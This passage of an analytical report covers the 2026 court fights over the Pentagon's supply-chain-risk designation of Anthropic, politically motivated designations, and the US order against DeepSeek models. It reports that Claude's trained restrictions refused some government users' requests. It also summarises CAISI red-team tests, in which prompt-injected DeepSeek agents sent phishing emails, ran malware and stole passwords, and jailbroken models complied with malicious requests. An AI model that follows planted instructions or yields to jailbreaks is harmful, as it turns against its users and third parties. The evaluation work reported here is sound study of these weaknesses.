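Lin saw no urgency that could excuse the lack of notice, because the Pentagon could protect itself from any danger in future versions of Claude by not installing them. She found that a chance to appeal within 30 days after the decision did not fix this, because the government needs a strong reason to make a company wait until after a decision to contest it. She also refused to call the errors harmless, since Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information.

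In her due process ruling, she expected that the Pentagon could lawfully make many designations under Section 3252 without prior notice. Anthropic won on due process because it was an American company that did a lot of business with the federal government, and because the Pentagon had not shown an emergency.

The statute's limit on court review did not prevent review here, since the government had filed its entire record publicly. Lawfare had argued that Anthropic could still have brought its constitutional claims even if Hegseth had restricted disclosure. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a law does not block such claims unless Congress clearly says so, and Section 3252 does not mention them.

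Lin also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Unlike the D.C. Circuit in Hesai's case, she decided to cancel the designation outright. The errors in Hesai's case were only procedural, but the Pentagon had also misapplied the statute to Anthropic. Her injunction had already suspended the orders for five months, and the government could not show that this had harmed national security.

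### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Section 4713

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation without saying that the Pentagon was right. It called the case "novel and difficult", particularly on what counts as a supply chain risk and what counts as urgent, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It also asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. The law firm Jones Walker predicted that the technical argument for the designation would fail if the judges read the record as Lin had. But the majority based its decision largely on what Anthropic does before delivery, while Lin's main finding was about what the company could do afterward.

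Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Rao joined. They found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under Section 4713, and they gave three reasons. First, Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it does not want the model to perform. Second, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Third, a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

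These reasons do not depend on Anthropic being a saboteur. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" its product in this sense without a bad motive.

This reading has some merit. Congress wrote "any person" here but "an adversary" in Section 3252, and it attached the word "maliciously" to only one item in the list. Restrictions that a developer trains into a model also shape its design and can deny a user some function.

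But the other items in the list, such as sabotage and malicious functions, suggest hostile acts, and judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. If "manipulate" just means deliberately shaping a product, every software company manipulates its own products, and only the words about denying or disrupting use would exclude anyone from the definition. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) notes that the majority used a dictionary for key parts of its reading and argues that Congress's own statements about the law describe different threats.

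Suppose a mapping company sells the army software that will not display private homes, and the contract states this limit. On the majority's reading, the company might be a supply chain risk because it deliberately designed its product to deny the user a function. The Pentagon would still have to find that national security required excluding the company and that no milder measure would work, but a deferential court would rarely reject those findings. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

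The best reply is that the mapping company's restriction is easy to describe and test, while a model trained on broad principles may refuse in situations that neither side foresaw. This difference would justify treating AI differently from most software. It would also apply to most leading AI models, since other developers also train their models to refuse some requests.

The court rejected the due process claim because, Katsas wrote, the Pentagon "promptly notified the company of the exclusion and its supporting rationale" and then gave it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. He held that notice and a hearing after the decision were enough. He did not hold that Anthropic lacked a protected interest, or that the Constitution has no role in purchasing decisions.

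Section 4713 expressly allows this order of events in urgent cases, and Morse describes the ruling as upholding Anthropic's immediate exclusion on urgent grounds.

Katsas did not mention *Hesai* when he stated this holding, although another panel of the same court had decided that case only five weeks earlier. One panel of the D.C. Circuit cannot overrule another, so the two decisions have to be reconciled, most likely through the exception for emergencies. The Pentagon had given no reason specific to Hesai for skipping notice, but in Anthropic's case it could point to a particular product that it was using during a war. This difference does not settle whether the Pentagon had a good reason to skip the letter.

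Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, but this must be a slip for "did not", because otherwise she would have agreed with the majority. She had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing. Since she disagreed with the majority on the same record and the same statute, the difference between Sections 3252 and 4713 cannot fully explain the split with the California court.

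### Where the two courts really disagreed

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Orders reviewed | The President's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February; the Section 3252 designation | The Section 4713 designation |
| Whose acts create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Kind of risk | Covert sabotage | Restrictions or changes that could stop Claude from working as the Pentagon needs |
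| Was immediate action justified? | No | Yes |
| Was a hearing afterwards enough? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Designation upheld |

Much of the disagreement comes from the different statutes the courts applied. Section 3252 requires a risk from an adversary, while Section 4713 covers a risk from "any person", so the courts could both be right about the statutes they applied. If they are, Congress has given the Pentagon a narrow power to exclude hostile suppliers and a broad one to exclude suppliers whose products it cannot rely on. Anthropic's victory under Section 3252 would then matter less, because the Pentagon could achieve much the same exclusion under Section 4713.

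The scope of the orders mattered too. Lin reviewed a ban that covered the whole federal government and a boycott that the government's lawyers would not defend. It would have been hard for her to find that national security required agencies with no military role to stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit considered only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, a much narrower restriction.

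The courts considered much of the same evidence but used it to answer different questions. Lin asked whether the CDC's trouble with Claude suggested malice, and found no sign that the agency thought it did. The majority in Washington considered a refusal relevant even if nobody meant any harm, because it showed that Anthropic's restrictions could hinder the government. This difference follows fairly naturally from the two statutes.

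The dispute over the military operation is harder to explain this way. Katsas wrote that it left the Pentagon uncertain about Claude. But in the California case, it was undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before any of the orders, that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. Officials might still have doubted him or worried about the next operation, but they could have asked him about either before designating the company.

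The D.C. Circuit's case also covered later events. By the time the court ruled, Anthropic had been able to respond to the designation, the Pentagon had reaffirmed it in June, and the company had challenged it again. The California case was about decisions that the government made within a few days in February and March. This difference helps explain why Katsas said that Anthropic had a fair opportunity to contest its exclusion while Lin said that it had none beforehand, and the two statements are compatible.

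Lin and the majority viewed deference differently. Lin accepted the Pentagon's expertise but wanted some concrete basis for its prediction. The majority thought weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. Politics may have played some part, since Trump appointed both judges in the majority. But it does not fully explain the result, because a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson.

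The courts disagree most sharply over urgency, because the same department issued both designations on the same day, based on much the same concerns. The Pentagon's best argument is that it was fighting a war and could not let contractors build Claude into more of its systems while it exchanged letters with Anthropic. Swingle said the need for speed was also why the Pentagon had not chosen a less intrusive measure.

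The Pentagon's conduct does not fit this argument well. It gave itself 180 days to stop using Claude and required Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime. Phasing out even a dangerous product can be sensible if removing it at once would disrupt operations, but a department that can keep using a product for that long can usually wait one more week for a reply. The Pentagon could also have told contractors to pause any new use of Claude during that week. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

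Lin therefore has the better argument about prior notice, but it is less clear that notice would have changed the outcome. The Pentagon stopped relying on the kill switch in March and still reaffirmed the designation in June, which suggests that the technical mistake was not decisive. The reaffirmation may also show that officials who have publicly called a decision final, as Hegseth did on 27 February, are unlikely to reverse it once the company gets to answer.

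### Rehearing and appeal

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It objects that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions. The company warns that American firms could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports.

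By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse predicted that day that it would, because the D.C. Circuit has overturned panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, however, and full courts rarely rehear cases. If this one does, the designation will stay in force in the meantime unless the judges suspend it.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency order against it. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government must appeal Lin's final August ruling separately, and was expected to do so, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It is unclear whether it has. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a federal civil judgment, so the deadline would have passed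 around the end of October if the court entered judgment soon after the ruling.

If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin's ruling, the two appeals courts would disagree on whether the Constitution let the Pentagon designate Anthropic before hearing from it. The Supreme Court often takes a case to settle that kind of disagreement. The two courts would not necessarily conflict over the statutes, since each would have interpreted a different one.

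## How can a politically motivated designation be recognised and prevented?

The two courts that heard Anthropic's challenges also disagreed about motive. Judge Lin in California found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

Officials can misuse the power to designate to punish a critic, to pressure a company or country during a negotiation, or to favour a company by leaving it off a list where it belongs. American courts have a detailed test for punishment. They offer less protection against pressure, and almost none against favours, because a company that officials spare has no reason to sue.

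### Punishment and pressure

In March and April 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against five large American law firms. The orders told agencies to suspend the staff's security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings, and review government contracts with companies that hired the firms. Trump cited national security in the orders, but he also objected to whom the firms had represented or hired. Perkins Coie had worked for Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, and WilmerHale had rehired Robert Mueller after he investigated links between Trump's campaign and Russia.

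Trump withdrew the order against one of the five, Paul Weiss, a week after issuing it. Among other concessions, the firm had promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported. Free legal work does not make a lawyer safer to trust with secrets, so the deal is good evidence that the order was not mainly about security.

Bargaining over a designation can be proper. The US Treasury sanctioned Rusal because of its owner's control over the company, and lifted the sanctions once he gave up that control. A useful check is whether the concession that officials want would remove the danger they describe.

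The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic on 24 February 2026 gives a mixed result on this check. According to an account that the government did not dispute in the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting that day, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said nothing about its models being insecure. He still threatened to designate the company unless it allowed "all lawful uses". Agreeing would have removed any danger that the contract would keep the Pentagon from using Claude in some operation. But a saboteur would also have agreed, so agreeing would have done nothing about any danger of sabotage, which is the danger the Pentagon argued for in its risk memorandum a week later.

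A government can also use a designation to put pressure on another government. In May 2019, about a week after the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, Trump called the company very dangerous and said in the same remarks that he could imagine including it in a trade deal with China.

### The list that disappeared

On 13 February 2026, a new Section 1260H list appeared on the website of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and disappeared about an hour later. It added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, and dropped CXMT and YMTC, China's top makers of memory chips, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws List of Chinese Firms Linked to Military* (2026). A Pentagon official had asked for the withdrawal without giving a reason in the letter, which was obtained by Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks. The notice disappeared again the following evening,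 as Caixin Global's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026) reports.

The timing suggests that the Pentagon pulled the list for diplomatic reasons. The United States and China had agreed a trade truce in October 2025, and Trump had told reporters the day before the posting that he would visit China in April. Reuters had just reported that the administration had shelved several other measures aimed at Beijing, including a ban on China Telecom's American operations. But the Pentagon may have been correcting a mistake. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, said he hoped it had pulled the list because dropping the two chipmakers was an error.

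In June the Pentagon published a list that did include Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). If officials withheld the names for diplomatic reasons, they did so for only four months. Morrison Foerster describes the June list as one of the few American actions openly aimed at China during that year's talks.

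Officials do not seem to have used the four months between the two lists to check their evidence. WuXi AppTec had been on the February list, and its June listing still rested on misread sources. The short-lived February list also "roiled" the companies' shares, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026). Alibaba threatened to sue but had no listing to challenge until June.

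Governments sometimes trade such measures openly. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have stopped thousands more Chinese firms from buying American technology. After the two countries' truce in October, it suspended the rule for a year, and China suspended new controls on its exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need.

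Whether such a trade is a misuse depends partly on the statute. The Entity List exists to protect foreign policy interests as well as security, so officials may take diplomacy into account. Section 1260H gives them less room because it requires the Pentagon to identify the companies that meet a definition and to publish the list every year, though the June 2026 list came out about 17 months after the previous one.

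Even when a government can lawfully suspend a restriction in return for metals, doing so will make it harder to persuade a court or an ally that the restriction was urgent.

### How American courts test motive

A company that accuses the government of retaliating against its speech must normally show three things:

1. It said or did something that the First Amendment protects.
2. The government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking again.
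3. The speech was a substantial reason for the response.

The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech, but proving only that it could have is not enough.

How a government treats similar developers is better evidence of a political motive than the timing of a designation. Suppose an inspector closes a restaurant with rats the day after its owner criticises the mayor. The owner will lose if the inspector closes every restaurant with rats, but has a good case if half the restaurants in town have rats and the inspector closes only this one.

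Government contractors can have somewhat less protection. When officials end a contract, courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in getting its work done, an approach called Pickering balancing.

A company can also argue that the official reason was a pretext, whether or not speech was involved. The leading case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), about a plan to ask everyone in the 2020 census whether they were American citizens. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the explanation was contrived and sent the decision back.

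The ruling is fairly narrow. The Court accepted that officials can come into office with strong preferences and may have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones. Judges also normally look beyond the administrative record only after a strong showing of bad faith. The Court objected to Ross's decision because his stated reason seemed to have played no real part in it.

*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) is the government's best precedent for defending a decision despite hostile statements by the official who made it. As a candidate, Trump had called for a "total and complete shutdown" of Muslims entering the United States. As president, he restricted entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. Five justices considered his statements but upheld the policy because security concerns could reasonably explain it. They gave weight to an earlier worldwide review by several agencies.

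That ruling applies poorly to the designation of an American company. It concerned the entry of foreigners, where presidents have unusually wide powers. The policy also did not mention religion, whereas an order that names one company is harder to explain by general concerns. The legal question was different too, because the Court asked whether a legitimate reason could explain the policy, while a court hearing a retaliation claim asks what actually caused the government to act.

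### Was Anthropic punished for speaking?

The government argued that no speech was at issue because everything Anthropic said concerned a contract. Lin rejected this, since the company was discussing how far the government should use AI for surveillance and killing. She then relied on several facts as signs of retaliation:

- Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".
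- They announced the penalties on social media before anyone had written a risk analysis.
- The risk memorandum itself counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons why the risk had grown.
- Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which treats the company as essential to national security.
- Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum, told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a contract the day after the designation.
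- From April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that it was offering for cyber defence. News reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

Applying the census case, she also found that the Pentagon's stated reasons were a pretext. Michael finished his analysis one business day after Hegseth had ordered the result, and the government changed its explanation during the lawsuit. She contrasted this with a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court accepted an immigration decision that officials had spent six weeks reconsidering.

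The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain is a serious penalty, but it rejected the First Amendment claim on causation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the argument, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in July 2025. After Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, the Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only when the talks failed.

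The majority wrote that rhetoric like Hegseth's post "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an executive action is lawful. It also found that the post was mainly about the refused contract term. Judge Henderson, who dissented on the statute, did not reach the question.

Some of Lin's evidence is weaker than she suggests. She stressed that the penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal, but Hegseth had set that deadline before Amodei published his refusal, so the timing fits a failed negotiation equally well. On 9 January, Hegseth had also ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so the demand was general and not a response to one critic. The talks over Mythos prove little, because a government may need a product from a supplier it distrusts. The threat to compel supply is better evidence, at least against the charge of sabotage,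 because an army is unlikely to force a suspected saboteur to equip it.

The majority's argument also has gaps. Officials who tolerated two years of general advocacy may still have resented a public dispute that targeted them. The majority's remark about angry posts does not account for the memorandum, an official document that listed the company's press statements as part of the danger.

The scope of each order probably matters most in judging its motive. A dispute over military contract terms can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own supply chain, the only action the D.C. Circuit reviewed, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude or why Hegseth told military contractors to end even their private dealings with Anthropic. Lin's finding of retaliation is convincing for those wider orders, but the evidence on the narrower designation points more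 towards pressure to sign a contract.

The First Amendment gives a company little protection against that kind of pressure. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing to sell on certain terms may be principled but is not itself speech. The post allows for one exception, since a language model is partly built out of expression and the Supreme Court held in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with messages she opposed. Anthropic's complaint did not make this compelled-speech argument. A developer that silently refused the Pentagon's terms would therefore have had to rely mainly on the wording of the procurement statutes.

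### The law firm rulings

Four of the five law firms sued, and all four won in the federal trial court in Washington between May and June 2025. Judges Beryl Howell, John Bates, Richard Leon and Loren AliKhan each held that the order in their case violated the First Amendment. The government appealed.

Causation was much easier to prove in these cases than in Anthropic's. The orders themselves cited the firms' clients, lawsuits and former employees as reasons for the penalties. The firms had not refused to sell the government anything, so the government could not point to a failed negotiation as another explanation.

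The orders and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic are most alike in the pressure they put on outsiders. The orders required government contractors to disclose their dealings with the firms, which gave clients a reason to leave. Hegseth's ban worked in much the same way but went further. The Supreme Court had already held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into cutting ties with a group to punish its speech. A penalty that reaches a target's private customers is a strong warning sign of political motivation, because a government rarely needs one to protect its own systems.

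A few hostile remarks are not enough to prove retaliation. In 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected a retaliation claim by federal employee unions against another of Trump's executive orders because the insults appeared only in accompanying talking points and the order had a legitimate national security basis. Lin distinguished that case because the orders against Anthropic themselves contained the hostile language.

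The litigation record also understates how well pressure works. Nine law firms promised a total of about $940 million in free legal work, and eight of them had never been the subject of an order. No court ruled on whether the government could have lawfully penalised them.

### The case for leaving the decision to elected officials

A supplier's limits on how the military uses its product can be a real operational problem, even if the supplier is honest and announces them in advance. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but not the head of an AI company. The government's lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms privately.

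This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon insist on its terms and buy elsewhere if a company refuses them, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could do so. It is a weaker argument for a designation, because Congress is also elected and chose to allow designations only for certain risks and after certain steps. Accountability for military decisions also doesn't require officials to punish criticism. At the hearing in California, the government's lawyer would not say whether the government could end a contract purely to stop a company from criticising the President.

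Thayer agrees with Lin that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review. He disagrees with her about how much weight a court should give to operational uncertainty, and two of the three judges in Washington sided with him on that point.

### Which safeguards work?

Written criteria helped Anthropic more in California, where the Pentagon's complaints did not match the statute's definition, than in Washington, where the majority read a broader definition generously. The law firm orders applied no statutory criteria for naming a firm. Criteria can prevent favours only if officials must list everyone who meets them by a fixed date, and even that may not be enough, as the Pentagon's late 1260H list suggests.

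**Findings by career staff** are most useful when staff write them before a politician announces the result. In Anthropic's case, the main earlier finding was its security clearance, which was favourable. An outside firm's due diligence report, dated two days after the ultimatum, contained no evidence of the risks that the Pentagon later cited. Even the under secretary for intelligence, who should have written the risk assessment, is a political appointee. The census case shows that officials can also get another department to supply the reason they need, so a court should ask who requested a finding and when.

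**Notice to Congress** was required but failed as a safeguard. Hegseth's letters to the committees were incomplete, and Congress did not ask for more. Committees led by the president's party have little political reason to challenge such a letter, and those led by the other party cannot cancel a designation by themselves. The requirement is still worth having because a judge can find the omission of an explanation unlawful, as one did in California.

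**Published reasons** would have exposed the problem sooner. The notice to Anthropic mostly repeated the statute, and the memorandum's complaints about the press came out only because the company sued. The Pentagon must publish its reasons for adding a company to the Section 1260H list. In June it also explained that it had removed ten entities because they did not operate in the United States, but it gave no reason for withdrawing the February list. Requiring reasons for withdrawals and removals would take little effort and is the most practical check on favours. However, officials who know their reasons will be public can write blander ones.

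**Separation from contract negotiators** was missing altogether, since Michael both negotiated and assessed the risk. An official in both roles may mistake hard bargaining for hostility, and he can use the threat of a designation to get the terms he wants. Giving the assessment to someone else is easy and would probably do more than the other safeguards to stop designations from being used as a negotiating tool. It would not have been enough here, because Hegseth delivered the ultimatum and also made the final decision. But an independent assessor could have declined to support him, and he would then have had to explain in writing why he was going ahead anyway.

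## What changes when a model is designated instead of a company?

A company is a single legal person, but a model can exist in thousands of copies, many of them run or altered by people who have never dealt with its developer. Officials who designate a model therefore have to specify which copies the designation covers, and some of the people harmed by the decision may have no way to contest it. Both problems arise in the US government's order against DeepSeek.

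### What exactly is on the list?

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model, as Anthropic does with Claude. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and fine-tune them, meaning train them further.

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and by the end of the month Microsoft and Amazon were offering it from their own data centres. In February the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a copy it had fine-tuned to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. An official who wanted to ban "DeepSeek" could by then have meant the company, its phone app, the R1 weights on an American server, or Perplexity's version. Microsoft barred its employees from using the app but sold access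 to R1. Its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May 2025 that the app was off limits partly because it stored data in China.

Early government bans mostly concerned the DeepSeek app. New York barred it from state-managed devices and networks on 10 February 2025, and Virginia followed a day later, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). A Senate bill described in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* would cover the app and any successor "application or service" from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek. That wording would probably not cover DeepSeek's R1 model running on Microsoft's servers.

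The Department of Homeland Security went much further on 24 July 2026, when it ordered civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove any of their products already in use. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

R1 1776 clearly fits that description, but a model trained on R1's answers is a harder case. Developers call this method distillation, and DeepSeek has used it to make new versions of models by Meta and Alibaba. An American company could do the same without copying any of DeepSeek's weights. Read literally, the phrase might even cover an accounting program if R1 wrote some of its code. Agencies may also struggle to find out what a supplier has used, as Udinmwen reports in *DHS orders federal agencies to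 eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026).

### How the DeepSeek order came about

The department acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also created Section 4713. An interagency council recommends excluding a supplier or product. The secretaries of defence and homeland security and the director of national intelligence can each then order the exclusion for their own parts of government. The intelligence director's office issued the first such order in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

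Several agencies had restricted DeepSeek long before, though not always because it was Chinese. The Navy warned its personnel not to use DeepSeek in January 2025, then explained that it already barred public AI tools, including ChatGPT, from official work (TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*). In December 2025 Congress passed a law against using DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Yet when the Pentagon designated Anthropic in March 2026, DeepSeek had no comparable designation, as Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) noted, though that comparison was out of date by July.

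The order probably changed little inside the agencies. Many already blocked DeepSeek on their networks, and the Department of Agriculture had recorded a single attempt to open it, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. The order matters more to companies that sell software built on DeepSeek's weights. It does not bind private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026)), but experts expect it to influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose (The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026)). A firm with both public and private customers may well drop DeepSeek to avoid maintaining two versions of its product.

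### Who can contest the listing of a model?

DeepSeek has the clearest right to object. Under the 2018 act, the council must notify any supplier it recommends excluding, share its reasons as far as security allows, and give the supplier 30 days to answer. A supplier named in an order can then petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. These rights come from the statute, so DeepSeek would not need the U.S. presence that a constitutional claim requires. The published notice contains no statement from the company, and outsiders cannot tell whether it replied.

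DeepSeek also has little financial reason to defend other people's copies of R1. It released the model under a royalty-free licence, so it loses no fees when an American host stops selling access.

The host or fine-tuner has more at stake and knows facts that DeepSeek does not. Perplexity, for example, could show where its servers are and how it changed R1. But the act gives notice and an appeal only to suppliers that the order names, and it bars most other lawsuits. A constitutional claim might survive that bar but would be difficult to win. Because the order accuses DeepSeek, not Perplexity, Perplexity would struggle to show the reputational damage that the stigma-plus rule requires. The government could also compare the order to the Colorado tax increase of 1915, which affected so many people that nobody was owed an individual hearing.

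Whether a given product uses DeepSeek at all, though, is plainly an individual question. Suppose an agency removes a translation tool because a competitor said it was built on R1, but the maker says it trained the model from scratch. That dispute is about one company's conduct, and the maker can prove its case with training records, so it has a good argument for a hearing before it loses the contract.

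Only the agencies that use the products have a procedure of their own. They can ask the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for an exception within 60 days of the order, giving a "compelling justification" and any other safeguards they propose. A fine-tuner's most practical option is therefore to persuade an agency customer to apply. But if the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, about four weeks before the department published the order, so a supplier that first learned of it in October would have been too late.

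### The No Adversarial AI Act

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would make such bans routine. The same interagency council would publish and regularly update a list of AI produced or developed by foreign adversaries, currently China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025)). Agencies could use listed AI only with approval from Congress and the White House budget office, MeriTalk reported. The bill does not appear to have become law, and the Department of Homeland Security relied on the 2018 act for its order a year later.

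A published list has advantages over an order that stays unpublished for three months. Suppliers could check the list before building a product, and fine-tuners would learn of a listing when everyone else did.

The removal procedure is less satisfactory. A company would have to prove that it does not use an adversary's technology, according to SC Media's *Federal ban on adversarial AI sought by new bipartisan House bill*. That works for a company listed by mistake, such as the maker of the translation tool. But a company that openly uses R1 could not get off the list even if it had fixed whatever was dangerous about the model, because the test is where the model came from, not what it does. In Kadi's second case, the EU's Court of Justice put the burden on officials instead, requiring them to prove at least one sufficient reason for the listing.

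Officials can easily check a model's origin, and a rule based on origin may make sense for a few very sensitive systems. But origin is a poor measure of risk for a file that anyone can copy, inspect and retrain.

### Four different risks

The order cites DeepSeek's servers in China, the personal data its service collects, flaws in its phone app and possible malware in its models. Other critics worry about propaganda or help with weapons and hacking. These risks don't all apply to the same copies of the models.

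| Risk | DeepSeek's own app | R1 on an American server | A fine-tuned copy on an American server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaches China | Yes | No, unless the host sends it there | No, unless the host sends it there |
| Security weakness | In the app and the model | In the model | Unknown until someone tests the copy |
| Political bias | Yes | Yes | Possibly reduced |
| Dangerous capability | DeepSeek can restrict or withdraw access | Nobody can recall the weights | May be greater or smaller than the original's |

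Data flow is the strongest reason for banning the app, but it doesn't apply to R1 running on a computer that isn't connected to the internet. Data flow problems can also be fixed. According to TechSpot, the House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2024 because it might send congressional data to unapproved cloud services, then announced in September 2025 that it would introduce Copilot with extra data protections. The House could easily reverse its ban because it had specified the risk.

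Evidence on the other three risks comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the results.

CAISI tested the security of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Testers planted malicious instructions in the material the agents were working on. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. This is good evidence against using DeepSeek's weights for such work, even on an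 American server.

A related test covered jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a model's safety training. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This endangers other people more than the agency that uses the model, because the agency's own staff are unlikely to ask it for help with a crime.

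CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as U.S. reference models did. This matters much more for a model that drafts briefings on Taiwan than for one that sorts invoices.

The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, so if officials listed models for dangerous capability alone, they would have had to start with the American ones. A model that agrees to help a hacker but does so badly may be less dangerous than a more capable one that usually refuses.

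Eric Hartford, a developer who fine-tunes open models, objected that the evaluation presented ordinary weaknesses as a national security threat without showing any backdoor or theft of data. He is right that CAISI's published findings include neither. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the evaluation easier to criticize by announcing the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Two of the headline findings, that DeepSeek costs more to use and that downloads have risen by nearly 1,000 per cent, have no bearing on whether it is safe.

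The headline figures are also hard to interpret. "Twelve times more likely" could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent or 60 per cent against 5 per cent, and an agency might accept the first but not the second. An agency that wants to run a model on its own machines also needs to know how DeepSeek compares with other open models, which can't be worked out from an average for the American group. The newest DeepSeek model in the test was about 11 months old when the department signed its order. These limits don't make the security results wrong, but the results cover only three particular models.

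### The EU's procedure for models with systemic risk

The European Union already has a procedure for designating individual models, in its AI Act. It concerns safety duties, not hostile suppliers. The developer of a designated model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, but may go on selling it. The procedure applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and works as follows:

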